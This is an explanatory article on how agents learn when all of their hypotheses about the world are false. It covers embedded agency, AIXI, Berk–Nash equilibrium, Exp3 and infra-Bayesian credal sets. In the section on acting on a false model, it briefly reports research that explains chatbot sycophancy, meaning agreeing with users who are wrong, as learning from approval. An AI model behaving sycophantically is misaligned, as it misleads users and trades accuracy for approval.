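# Learning and decision-making for agents embedded in a world larger than themselves

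## Why can an agent not hold a complete model of its world?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to act well in an environment it does not know. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a chess program, a robot or a person. Most of the theory places the agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game, and assumes that the agent considers at least one correct description of that environment. But robots and people are physical parts of the world they act in, and researchers call them embedded agents. An embedded agent shares its world with much that is as complex as itself, including other agents, so the assumption that it considers a correct description is very hard to maintain. Researchers use probability theory, the theory of computation and game theory to study what an agent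 can still learn, and how well it can still act, when every complete description of the world that it could consider is wrong.

### The standard picture of a learning agent

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out the standard picture in a very general form. At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. Suppose a woman has moved to a new town and takes a bus to work every morning. Her action is the choice between line 4 and line 9, her observation is whatever she notices on the way, and her reward is 1 if she arrives on time and 0 if she arrives late. The history is the record of all her actions, observations and rewards so far.

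A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. "Take line 4 until it has been late twice in a row, then switch" is a policy. The environment is whatever turns actions into observations and rewards; for the commuter, it is the drivers, the traffic and the weather. Mathematically, it is a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible response. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response.

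The commuter does not know her environment, so she starts with hypotheses about it and a prior, the probability she gives each hypothesis before her first ride. Suppose she thinks line 9 is either good, meaning late one day in ten, or bad, meaning late one day in two, and gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. Bayesian updating multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed outcome under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If line 9 is late on the first morning, the results before rescaling are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the bad line and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the good line. After rescaling, she believes with probability 5/6 that the line is bad.

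Regret measures how much reward such an agent loses compared with a stated benchmark, usually the best policy for the true environment. If the better line would get the commuter to work on time on an average of 20 of a month's 22 working days, and her own policy gets her there on time on 15, her regret for the month is 5. An agent that learns still loses some reward early on while it tries things out, but its total regret grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per day shrinks towards zero.

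Some environments contain traps, mistakes from which the agent can never recover. Leike's everyday example is crossing the street at the wrong time. The textbook model, from Marcus Hutter, has two possible environments. In one, the action "left" leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 at every step forever, and "right" leads to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that chooses wrongly has a regret of m after m steps, and an agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of m/2 in both environments, so no policy does well in both. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) assigns the two environments prior probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Bayesian updating identifies the true environment with certainty after one step, but by then the agent can no longer change its outcome.

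Theorists usually exclude traps by assumption. Leike's version, recoverability, concerns an agent that behaves as badly as possible up to some time and then switches to the best policy. The gap between its prospects and those of an agent that followed the best policy from the start must shrink to zero as the switch comes later. Given this assumption, and some conditions on how the agent weighs near rewards against distant ones, Leike proves that if a policy's value converges on average to the best achievable, its regret grows more slowly than time. Without recoverability, an agent faces a dilemma. To end up acting optimally in every environment, it has to enter the traps as well, since any of them might hide a large reward.

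The remaining assumption is realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Both of the commuter's hypotheses give line 9 a fixed rate of lateness. If the bus is late on exactly the days when a bridge opens for a ship, both hypotheses are false, however many mornings she observes. She could add a hypothesis about bridges, but she cannot add every possible hypothesis. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner whose initial hypotheses include every conceivable environment.

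Leike shows that if a Bayesian agent's prior gives the true environment a probability w above zero, a condition called realizability, the agent's estimate of how much reward its own policy will bring converges to the truth. The proof uses the fact that the agent's overall forecast is the average of its hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by the prior, so it never gives an event less than w times the event's true probability. When w is zero, this lower bound is also zero, so the proof fails and the agent's predictions may never converge.

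### Agents inside their worlds

Leike calls the picture above dualistic because it treats agent and environment as separate things that interact only through the agent's actions and the observations and rewards it receives. He considers it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go but often false for agents in the real world. Demski and Garrabrant's survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the difference through two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy acts in the real world. She has no controller, is smaller than that world, and is made of the same materials as everything else in it. She can also reason about and change herself.

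The survey divides Emmy's difficulties into four areas. Decision theory concerns what it means to choose the best action when one's own action is another fact about the world. Robust delegation is about building, or becoming, a more capable successor that keeps the original goals. Subsystem alignment is about keeping the agent's internal processes from pursuing goals of their own. This section concerns the area Demski and Garrabrant call embedded world-models, which is about how to make models that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world they describe. They rightly warn that the areas are entangled, since self-reference comes up in more than one of them. The loss of realizability falls under embedded world-models, and three separate arguments lead to it, based on size, the computation required, and self-reference.

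### Size

An agent with 10 bits of memory has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible internal states. If the rest of its world has only 10 more bits, the whole world, agent included, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. Each state of the agent's memory then has to represent 1,024 states of the world on average. The agent cannot record the world's full current state, let alone store competing models of how one state leads to the next. More memory does not help, because every bit added to the agent is also added to the world. An exact copy of the world would include an exact copy of the agent, which would fill the whole memory and leave no room for the rest.

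A very large world can have a very short description, and some large worlds are easy to predict. The argument above misses this because it treats a hypothesis about the world as if it were a snapshot of it. Suppose the world outside the agent is a billion-bit counter that starts at zero and goes up by one at every tick. An agent of modest size could not store a copy of the counter, but the previous sentence describes its entire past and future. An agent that uses 40 bits to count along will predict all billion bits correctly for the first trillion ticks, because the higher digits stay at zero.

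Our own world might have a short description too. Leike notes that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that he knows of no evidence that the physical universe is not. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than the world could in principle know the true laws of physics and starting conditions. But it could work out at most a rough version of what follows from them. For example, the equations that govern air flow fit on a page, but forecasting a week's weather still takes a supercomputer.

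A Bayesian agent has to compute what its hypotheses predict, because it updates by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the latest observation. If the agent cannot compute the second number, it does not know how much credit the hypothesis has earned. It may therefore store a true description of its world and still be unable to use it as a hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant call the resulting condition logical uncertainty, which is doubt about what one's own beliefs imply, as opposed to doubt about the facts. The world's size is still an obstacle where its details follow no short rule and the agent would need them all. Otherwise, the argument that an agent cannot hold a complete model rests mainly on how much computation predictions require.

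### Cost

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses do not include the truth. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argued that an agent is computationally more complex than any one of its hypotheses because it has to work with all of them, so it does not fit into its own hypothesis space.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 hypotheses, and predicting the next step under each takes a million operations. If the hypotheses share no work, the agent performs a billion operations per step before it weighs the hypotheses or plans anything. If the agent is also part of the world, an exact prediction of the world must include an exact prediction of the agent, which takes at least a billion operations unless some shortcut exists. Each of the agent's hypotheses takes only a million, so none of them is the true one. Adding the true hypothesis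 would not help, because the agent would then have to compute with it as well, and an exact prediction of the agent would need even more operations.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this problem irreflexivity and extends it to agents that model each other. If one agent has a perfect model of a second, the second cannot have a perfect model of the first, because that model would contain a perfect model of the second agent. Kosoy's summary on AXRP was that Bayesian agents hold "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They consider only hypotheses they have enough computing power to evaluate, so they give this belief probability one, and no observation can change it.

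A commenter on the 2025 post doubted that learning is blocked when individual hypotheses take a lot of computation to evaluate. In the commenter's example, a learner sees networks of points and lines, each network labeled with a number, and has to find out which of two rules produces the numbers. One rule gives the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. No efficient method is known for computing either number on large networks. But a learner who may choose the network can ask about one in which every point connects to every other. The first rule gives the total number of points and the second gives 1, so the learner can identify the rule with a single question and no hard computation.

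The example is sound and shows that the computational argument is not a general theorem about learning. The reply on the same page was that such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that anyone could specify a feasibly learnable class of hypotheses that contains an exact description of the real universe. Even in the example, the learner has found the right rule but cannot compute the number it gives for a large new network, and an agent that has to plan needs such answers. The argument therefore applies most strongly to the agents of the standard picture, which compute what each hypothesis predicts both to score their hypotheses and to choose their actions.

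### Self-reference

Even a forecaster with unlimited memory and computation can be wrong about someone who hears its prediction and acts against it. For example, a person could ask whether she will order tea or coffee, hear "tea", and order coffee. Kosoy uses this kind of case on AXRP to explain why an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. Leike describes a machine built to do the same thing: it requests a prediction of whether it is more likely to output 0 or 1, then outputs whichever one the prediction rates less likely. *Embedded Agency* gives a version in which someone has to map the final route of a road still under construction, while the builders look at each draft and build the road to make it wrong.

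The contradiction arises only if the agent learns the forecast before it acts and is able to defy it. A forecast the agent doesn't see can be perfectly accurate. But an agent with a complete model of the world already has the forecast, because the model covers the agent's next action. If the agent always does what the model forecasts, there is no contradiction, but a forecast of "tea" or of "coffee" would come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which the model should predict.

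Probabilities offer another way out. If Leike's machine receives a random answer, 0 or 1 with equal chance, then its output is also 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the answer was correct. So self-reference rules out a complete model that predicts with certainty, but allows some that predict with probabilities. In this respect it is a narrower obstacle than limited computing power. But better computers would not remove it, and it extends from the agent to its surroundings. Kosoy points out that if the environment contains agents that predict us, we cannot also predict them, or the same paradox returns.

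### AIXI

The clearest illustration is AIXI, an agent that nobody could build. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence without limits on computation. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program can simulate. (The exact class is slightly wider and includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approach from below.) The prior gives simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so 10 more bits reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards for less.

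AIXI's hypothesis class includes every environment that a program can simulate, and its memory is unlimited, so the size of the world is no obstacle. But AIXI itself is uncomputable. Leike proves that no program can even converge on AIXI's choices through successive guesses, because it can be impossible to tell whether two actions are exactly equal in value. Programs can converge on a policy that is nearly as good. AIXI is therefore harder to compute than any environment in its class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if an embedded AIXI's environment may contain a second AIXI, that environment falls outside the class, so the agent's hypotheses no longer include the true world.

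The same pattern appears in ordinary reinforcement learning. Most algorithms treat the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the next response depends only on the current state and action. Leike observes that a learning agent doesn't fit this description, because its actions depend on what it has learned over its whole history. An agent that assumes a Markov world therefore rules out other learners like itself. Widening the list of hypotheses usually fails for the reason given under cost, because the agent that handles the wider list is again more powerful than anything on it. The known exception is a special class of policies that Leike constructed for agents that play games with one another.

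Demski and Garrabrant argue that, contrary to a common criticism, AIXI does not strictly assume that the world is computable, because its predictions are nearly as good as those of any computable predictor, whatever the world is like. They knew of no such result for its actions. Every proof they could point to that an AIXI-like agent acts well assumed realizability. Even realizability does not always guarantee that AIXI acts well. Leike constructs a prior that gives heavy weight to environments in which any departure from some chosen policy leads to hell. With that prior, AIXI follows the policy as long as it yields a little reward, even if the policy is poor and the hell does not exist.

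An obvious repair would be to drop the separation between agent and environment and apply AIXI's simplicity prior to the whole sequence of actions and responses, so that the agent predicts its own behaviour along with everything else. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers had generally assumed this version fails, but that nobody appeared to have analysed it in detail or proved that it does.

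## What happens when all of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses are false?

An agent whose hypotheses are all false, a situation statisticians call misspecification, can still apply Bayes' rule. But rescaling the probabilities hides how badly every hypothesis predicted, so the agent gets no warning. It ends up favoring the false hypothesis closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy.

### The closest false hypothesis

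Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the true probabilities of some outcomes with the probabilities a hypothesis gives them. For each outcome, we take the natural logarithm of the true probability divided by the hypothesis's probability. The relative entropy is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the true probabilities. It is zero if the hypothesis is exactly right and positive otherwise.

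Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.25 or 0.75. The relative entropy for 0.75 is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25), or about 0.05. For 0.25 it is about 0.27. If the agent starts with equal probabilities, each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so the odds are 3 to the power of heads minus tails. After 100 tosses, with about 20 more heads than tails, the odds are about 3.5 billion to one. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) shows why the agent comes to favour the closer hypothesis, the one with the lower relative entropy. The probability of the other shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between the two relative entropies.

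The general result goes back to Berk (1966), *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, which proved that, under certain conditions, the agent's probability ends up concentrated on a particular set of hypotheses. For repeated independent observations, these are the hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters.

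The hypothesis closest to the truth may not lead to the best decisions. Suppose a bookmaker offers the agent tickets at 70 cents each that pay a dollar if the coin lands heads. An agent that is sure of the 0.75 bias expects to gain 5 cents per ticket, so it buys every time. But the true chance of heads is 0.6, so the agent loses 10 cents per ticket on average. If it had been sure of the 0.25 bias, which is much further from the truth, it would have refused every ticket and lost nothing.

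Now suppose the coin is fair, so that the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. The odds are still 3 to the power of heads minus tails. In 10,000 tosses, that difference is typically about 100 either way, which gives odds of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to one. In 96 out of 100 such runs, the odds are at least 729 to one. The agent therefore becomes nearly certain of a false hypothesis, and chance determines which one. If the tossing continues, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, and the agent keeps switching from near certainty in one bias to near certainty in the other, forever. Berk had already found that probabilities need not converge when several hypotheses are left.

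Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use a similar coin, with hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.8, to show that misspecification also slows learning. If the true bias is 0.8, the agent has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of favouring the wrong hypothesis after 50 tosses. If the true bias is 0.6, it has about a 1 in 10 chance of favouring the worse one.

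Adding more hypotheses solves only part of the problem. An agent that considers every bias between 0 and 1 will learn that the fair coin is fair, but it will still assume that the tosses are independent. Suppose the outcomes come in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long block of heads, about two thirds of all outcomes so far have been heads, so the agent expects more heads just as a block of tails twice as long begins. The reverse happens at the end of each long block of tails.

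Adding hypotheses can make a Bayesian agent's predictions worse. Grünwald and van Ommen ran an experiment in linear regression, where the task is to predict a number from several input variables. Under every hypothesis, all data points had the same amount of random noise, but in fact about half had none. For roughly the first 100 data points, the squared error of the Bayesian predictions was about three times that of the best available hypothesis. The predictions were also overconfident. Including models with up to 100 variables instead of 50 meant that the predictions took more data to recover, although the best hypothesis needed only a few variables. When one of the hypotheses was true, the extra models did no harm.

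The cause was a forecast that averaged many hypotheses and resembled none of them. This average was very accurate on the noiseless points, which earned it a good score by the logarithmic measure that Bayesian updating rewards. Its errors elsewhere cost it less by that measure but made its squared error large. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to provoke the failure. They also tested a remedy called SafeBayes, which lets each observation change the probabilities by less than Bayes' rule prescribes, and it did well whether or not the hypotheses included the truth. They note that this kind of failure cannot occur if the set of hypotheses is convex, meaning that every mixture of hypotheses is also a hypothesis, but for ordinary regression such a set would be impractically large. (Credal sets, which infra-Bayesian agents use as hypotheses, are convex, but such an agent does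 not have to pick out one member as the truth.)

### Acting on a false model

So far the agent has only watched. An agent that acts also influences which data it sees, and it chooses its actions using its false model. Suppose the commuter from earlier, who chooses between two bus lines, has two hypotheses. Under the first, line 4 is on time 80% of the time and line 9 only 30%. Under the second, the figures are reversed. In fact, line 4 is on time 60% of the time and line 9 is on time 90% of the time.

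If a few early rides lead her to favour the first hypothesis, she takes line 4. It is on time for 60% of her rides, which is closer in relative entropy to 80% than to 30%, so her confidence in the first hypothesis grows as she keeps riding it. A month on line 9 would have pushed her strongly towards the second hypothesis, but she no longer takes that line. As a result, she arrives late on six or seven more working days a month than she needs to.

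Esponda and Pouzo call such a resting point a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The agent's policy must be optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs must give probability only to the hypotheses closest to the truth on the data that this policy produces. An ordinary Nash equilibrium instead requires the beliefs to be correct. The commuter on line 4 satisfies both Berk–Nash conditions. She would also satisfy them if she had settled on line 9, so luck in the first weeks can decide which equilibrium she reaches.

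One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples concerns an instructor who praises or criticises students after a test. Her comments have no effect on their scores, which vary at random, so a student's score is likely to rise after an unusually bad test and fall after an unusually good one. She overlooks this and attributes the changes to her comments. Since she mostly criticises bad scores and praises good ones, she concludes that criticism helps and praise hurts. In equilibrium, she criticises even some students who did better than average.

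Under some false models, no single action is stable. In another of their examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The seller assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but the true line is outside the range he considers. If he always charges 2, his best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, which would bring in 100, so he raises the price. If he always charges 10, every line that fits his data predicts revenue of at least 53 at the low price, so he lowers the price. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which he charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. He then wrongly expects each price to bring in about 66.7.

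A false model can also be harmless. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker who pays a progressive income tax but wrongly believes that every extra dollar is taxed at the same rate. If she fits a straight line to her tax bills without fixing the intercept at zero, she learns the correct rate on an extra dollar at her own level of income and works as much as she should. If she instead assumes that this rate equals the average rate on her whole income, she underestimates the tax on an extra dollar and works too much.

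Esponda and Pouzo prove that every such problem with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one equilibrium, provided the hypotheses do not rule out outcomes that can occur (their exact condition is somewhat weaker). They do not prove that behaviour settles, but they prove that if the behaviour of agents who maximise their immediate expected reward does settle, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The proof adds small random changes to the rewards so that behaviour varies smoothly with beliefs. In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020) narrow the possible endpoints further by showing that an agent's action can persist in the long run only if it is optimal under every one of the closest hypotheses, not just under some of them.

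Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out what happens when behaviour need not settle. Their agent uses Thompson sampling, a popular method that picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. They give a complete account for two hypotheses and two actions with normally distributed rewards. When the hypotheses recommend different actions, there are three possibilities:

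- Each action produces data that favour the hypothesis recommending it. The agent becomes certain of one hypothesis, and chance decides which, as with the commuter.
- Both actions produce data that favour the same hypothesis, and the agent becomes certain of that one.
- Each action produces data that favour the other hypothesis. The agent's beliefs then swing back and forth forever, much like the seller's.

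The agent's regret grows in proportion to time if its beliefs keep swinging between hypotheses, or if it becomes certain of a hypothesis that recommends the wrong action. Dai and colleagues also find that with many hypotheses and a mild symmetry assumption, the agent tends to concentrate its beliefs on one or a few hypotheses instead of swinging among all of them.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply a broader version of the Berk–Nash idea to language models. The method starts with all possible actions and repeatedly removes any that is not optimal under some belief that best fits the data from the remaining actions, until no more can be removed. Every action that a misspecified Bayesian learner keeps returning to must be among those left, even if the learner never settles. Xu and colleagues use this to explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users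 who are wrong. They argue that the chatbot learns from users' approval and has no hypothesis that separates approval from accuracy. They report that the behaviour of six families of models in experiments matched their predictions. However, the same behaviour could arise without anything like Bayesian learning inside the models.

### Competing with the best expert

Agnostic learning, a standard approach in learning theory, is a good response to these problems because it doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. It compares the learner with the best member of a given list, whose members are usually called experts. An expert can be any rule for choosing actions, such as "always buy the ticket" or "never buy it". In the biased coin example, a learner that scores these two rules by the money they make soon discovers that buying loses 10 cents a time and stops buying, without having to learn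 the coin's bias.

Exp3 is a well-known algorithm of this kind for bandit problems, in which the learner sees only the result of the action it took. It starts by giving every expert the same weight. In each round it follows an expert drawn at random with probability proportional to its weight, observes a loss between 0 and 1, and divides that loss by the probability of choosing that expert. The division makes up for the rounds in which the expert was not chosen, so the estimated losses are right on average. Exp3 then reduces the expert's weight by a factor exponential in the estimated loss.

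With N experts and T rounds, a suitably tuned Exp3 has an expected regret of at most √(2TN ln N) compared with the best single expert. For ten experts and 100,000 rounds, that is about 2,150, or 0.02 per round. The guarantee does not assume that losses follow fixed probabilities, and it holds even if an opponent who knows the algorithm sets the losses to hurt it, as long as the opponent cannot foresee its random draws.

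This is enough when the agent's life consists of separate episodes, with nothing carried over between them. An agent with a finite list of hypotheses can then treat the best policy for each hypothesis as an expert and run Exp3 on these experts. It will do nearly as well as the best of these policies, even if every hypothesis is false. The commuter could stop relying on line 4 this way, because Exp3 would keep trying line 9 and would score it by her actual arrivals. The main drawback is that learning may take many episodes, since the list may have to be very long. If an episode consists of 20 choices between two actions, there are about a million possible sequences of actions. With one expert for each sequence, the bound is uninformative until about 29 million episodes have passed.

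The guarantee means much less when actions have lasting consequences. Suppose a fisherman can fish a lake lightly or heavily. When the lake is full, light fishing brings in 5 fish a day indefinitely. Heavy fishing brings in 8 on the first day but depletes the lake. After that, heavy fishing brings in 2 a day and light fishing 1, until a month of light fishing has restored the stock. On any given day, heavy fishing brings in more, so Exp3 learns to fish heavily and ends up with about 2 fish a day instead of 5. Its regret is still low, because regret here compares its catch with what other choices would have brought in on the same days, given the state in which Exp3 had left the lake.

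Longer trials solve this particular problem. If the fisherman commits to one method for two months at a time, light fishing brings in at least 180 fish per trial and heavy fishing at most 126, so Exp3 learns to fish lightly. But he has to know roughly how long the lake takes to recover, and he learns from one trial every two months instead of one a day. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) uses an Exp3-type rule to choose among false models in decision problems where the state carries over. In simulations, the rule found the model closest to the truth in relative entropy, and its regret grew more slowly than time. However, the closest model does not always lead to the best actions, as the ticket example shows.

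If the lake never recovers, heavy fishing is a trap, and longer trials don't help. Exp3 initially chooses each method with equal probability, so it has a 50% chance of ruining the lake on the first day.

A world that reacts to the agent's policy causes a different problem. Suppose a lender can predict how likely a borrower is to repay, and lends only if repayment is more likely than not. A loan is worth 10 to the borrower if he keeps the money and 4 if he repays. Suppose the borrower uses Exp3. Keeping the money is worth more whenever he gets a loan, so Exp3 shifts its weight towards keeping it until the lender stops lending. The borrower then gets nothing, while someone who reliably repays gets 4 every time. Exp3 cannot learn from its scores that reliably repaying is better, because it compares the two choices only after the lender has decided.

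## How can a hypothesis describe only part of the world?

A Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the agent might observe, including things the agent has no good way to predict. An incomplete hypothesis constrains some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. For example, knowing that a shop closes on Mondays is useful even to someone who can't predict the weather or who will be in the queue. To use such knowledge, an agent needs a way to express it in terms of probability and a way to choose actions when parts of the world have no probabilities.

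### Sets of probabilities

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and we know only that at most 25 are red. The chance of drawing a red ball is then between 0 and 0.25. A Bayesian would settle on one number in this range, perhaps by averaging, whereas an incomplete hypothesis keeps the whole range. Formally, it is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, so a chance of exactly 0.25 counts. "Convex" means that if two distributions belong to the set, every mixture of them does too.

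Let f be a function that gives the agent's reward for each possible outcome. Each distribution P in the credal set C gives f an expected value, E_P[f]. The value of f under the incomplete hypothesis is the lowest of these:

V_C(f) = min over P in C of E_P[f]

A ticket that pays 1 if the ball is black has an expected value between 0.75 and 1, so its value is the lower end of that range, 0.75. A ticket that pays 1 if the ball is red has a value of 0. The two values add up to only 0.75, although someone who holds both tickets is certain to receive 1. With a single probability distribution, the values would add up to 1. The gap of 0.25 is the width of the range of probabilities that the hypothesis allows for black.

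A credal set with one member is an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, and the set of all distributions represents complete ignorance. For an agent that acts over time, each member is a distribution over entire histories, so a credal set can describe a pattern that holds on some days without constraining the other days.

### Playing against Murphy

The maximin rule tells the agent to choose the policy whose worst-case expected reward is highest. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes this as a game against an imagined opponent called Murphy. The agent chooses a policy, and Murphy then picks the member of the credal set under which that policy does worst. Murphy can only pick from this set, so the more a hypothesis rules out, the less harm he can do.

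Suppose an agent sees one bit a day, a 0 or a 1. On even days, the bit is 1 with probability 0.8, whatever happened before. The agent knows nothing about odd days. Its credal set therefore contains every distribution over sequences of bits that obeys the even-day rule, including distributions where the odd bits are all 0, are coin flips, or depend on earlier bits. Each day the agent can bet on 0, bet on 1, or abstain. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet pays 0, and abstaining pays 0.5.

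On even days, Murphy has no freedom, and betting on 1 earns 0.8 on average. On odd days, he can make any bet lose, so betting guarantees 0, while abstaining earns 0.5. The best policy is therefore to bet on 1 on even days and abstain on odd days, which guarantees (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65 a day on average. The guarantee holds even if no computer could predict the odd bits.

The agent could also toss a coin on odd days to decide its bet, which would earn 0.5 on average if Murphy could not foresee the toss. Diffractor and Vanessa do not assume the agent has such a coin. An agent's random number generator is part of its world, so it might be biased or readable by others.

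Suppose the odd bits are all 0, and consider a Bayesian whose hypotheses all treat the days as independent tosses of the same coin. The bit is 1 on 80% of even days and never on odd days, so she learns that the frequency of 1s is 0.4 and always bets on 0. She wins on every odd day but on only one even day in five, and earns (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 a day. She never finds the even-day pattern, because her hypotheses all treat even and odd days alike. If someone instead set each odd bit to defeat her bet, she would earn at most 0.4 a day.

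The maximin agent sometimes earns less than the Bayesian. If the odd bits are all 1, the Bayesian learns a frequency of 0.9, always bets on 1 and earns 0.9 a day, while the maximin agent still earns 0.65. (A later section reports the downsides of this pessimism in experiments.) In return, the maximin agent gets a guarantee. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) explains that without probabilities for the different environments there is no average to take, so a meaningful guarantee has to cover the worst case. An agent that assumed the best case would bet on odd days expecting always to win, but nothing would ensure that it did.

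### Many hypotheses at once

An agent that has only the even-day hypothesis will abstain on odd days forever, however regular the odd bits are. It needs more hypotheses. Suppose it adds a narrow hypothesis, under which the even-day rule holds and the odd bits are all 0, to the broad one that leaves the odd bits open. The agent gives each hypothesis a prior weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and scores a policy π by the weighted average of its worst cases:

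V(π) = sum over hypotheses i of wᵢ × (min over P in Cᵢ of E_P[reward of π])

It is as if a lottery with known odds picked the hypothesis, and Murphy then picked the worst distribution within it.

The agent could instead merge the hypotheses by taking the union of their credal sets and adding mixtures to make the result convex. Murphy would then choose the hypothesis as well. In this example, the broad hypothesis already includes the possibility that the odd bits are all 0, so merging it with the narrow one leaves it unchanged.

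Suppose there are 100 odd days. Always abstaining earns 50. An agent could instead bet on 0 until a bet fails and abstain from then on. Under the narrow hypothesis, this policy earns 100. Under the broad one, Murphy does the most damage by making the first bet fail, and the agent earns 49.5 from the 99 days of abstaining that follow. If the agent gives the narrow hypothesis a weight of 2%, the betting policy scores 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 49.5 = 50.51, so the agent tries it. Any weight above about 1% is enough. An agent that takes the union scores the policy by its worst case, 49.5, so it never bets and never finds out that the odd bits are all 0.

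Weighted averaging therefore lets the agent risk a little reward to test a promising hypothesis, much as a Bayesian would. The result is still equivalent to a single credal set, whose members each combine one distribution from every hypothesis in the proportions given by the weights. (Revising these beliefs after an observation takes some extra bookkeeping, which the next section explains.)

Realizability now requires only that the environment satisfies at least one hypothesis in the class. This is a much weaker assumption than before, because the part of the world that a hypothesis leaves open can be far more complex than the agent. An environment may satisfy several hypotheses, as it does here if the odd bits are all 0. A policy's expected reward in an environment is at least its value under each hypothesis that the environment satisfies.

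On its own, the assumption is easy to meet, because the set of all distributions is a credal set and every environment satisfies it. But in the betting example this hypothesis guarantees only 0.5 a day, which the agent gets by never betting. To do better, the agent needs hypotheses that are true but also narrow enough to be useful. If none in its class describes the even-day pattern, the agent will miss it, just as the Bayesian did.

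### From Knight to infra-Bayesianism

Uncertainty without probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. His 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* separated it from risk, where the probabilities are known. In the same year, John Maynard Keynes argued that some probabilities have no numerical value and that we cannot always say which of two probabilities is larger (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Historical appendix* on imprecise belief).

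From the 1970s on, the philosopher Isaac Levi developed a theory of belief based on convex sets of probability distributions. He argued that it can be rational to refuse to name a probability, because the evidence may make any exact number "unwarranted and arbitrary". He wanted the sets to be convex because he saw a mixture of two rival distributions as a possible way to settle the conflict between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty with convexity, which is that two events can be independent under each of two distributions but dependent under their mixture. For example, suppose one distribution gives a coin a 90% chance of heads on every toss and the other gives it 10%. Under either one, the result of the first toss doesn't change the probability of heads on the second, but under an equal mixture, heads on the first toss makes heads on the second much more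 likely.

A tennis example from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin (1982) shows what credal sets can and cannot express. In the first match, we know the players are equally good. In the second, we have never heard of either player. In the third, we know one player is much better but not which one. A Bayesian might give each player a 50% chance in all three. Credal sets distinguish the first match, with a range close to 0.5, from the second, with a range from 0 to 1. But they treat the second and third almost alike, because a convex set that contains chances near 0 and near 1 must contain every chance in between. Gärdenfors and Sahlin distinguished all three matches by also rating how reliable each probability is.

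Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) built a full theory of statistics on these ideas and made "imprecise probability" their usual name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* lists psychology, linguistics and behavioural economics among the other fields that now use such models.

An agent can use credal sets without adopting maximin. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Bradley's thesis on uncertainty and decision-making describes the rule Walley favoured as more permissive. It excludes an option only if some other option does better under every distribution. On an odd day in the betting example, both rules allow betting on 0, betting on 1 and abstaining. If abstaining paid 0.45 instead of 0.5, Levi's rule would forbid it, because under every distribution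 at least one of the bets has an expected value of 0.5 or more. Walley's rule would still allow abstaining, since neither bet beats it under every distribution. Maximin would require abstaining, unless the agent could choose its bet by tossing a secret coin.

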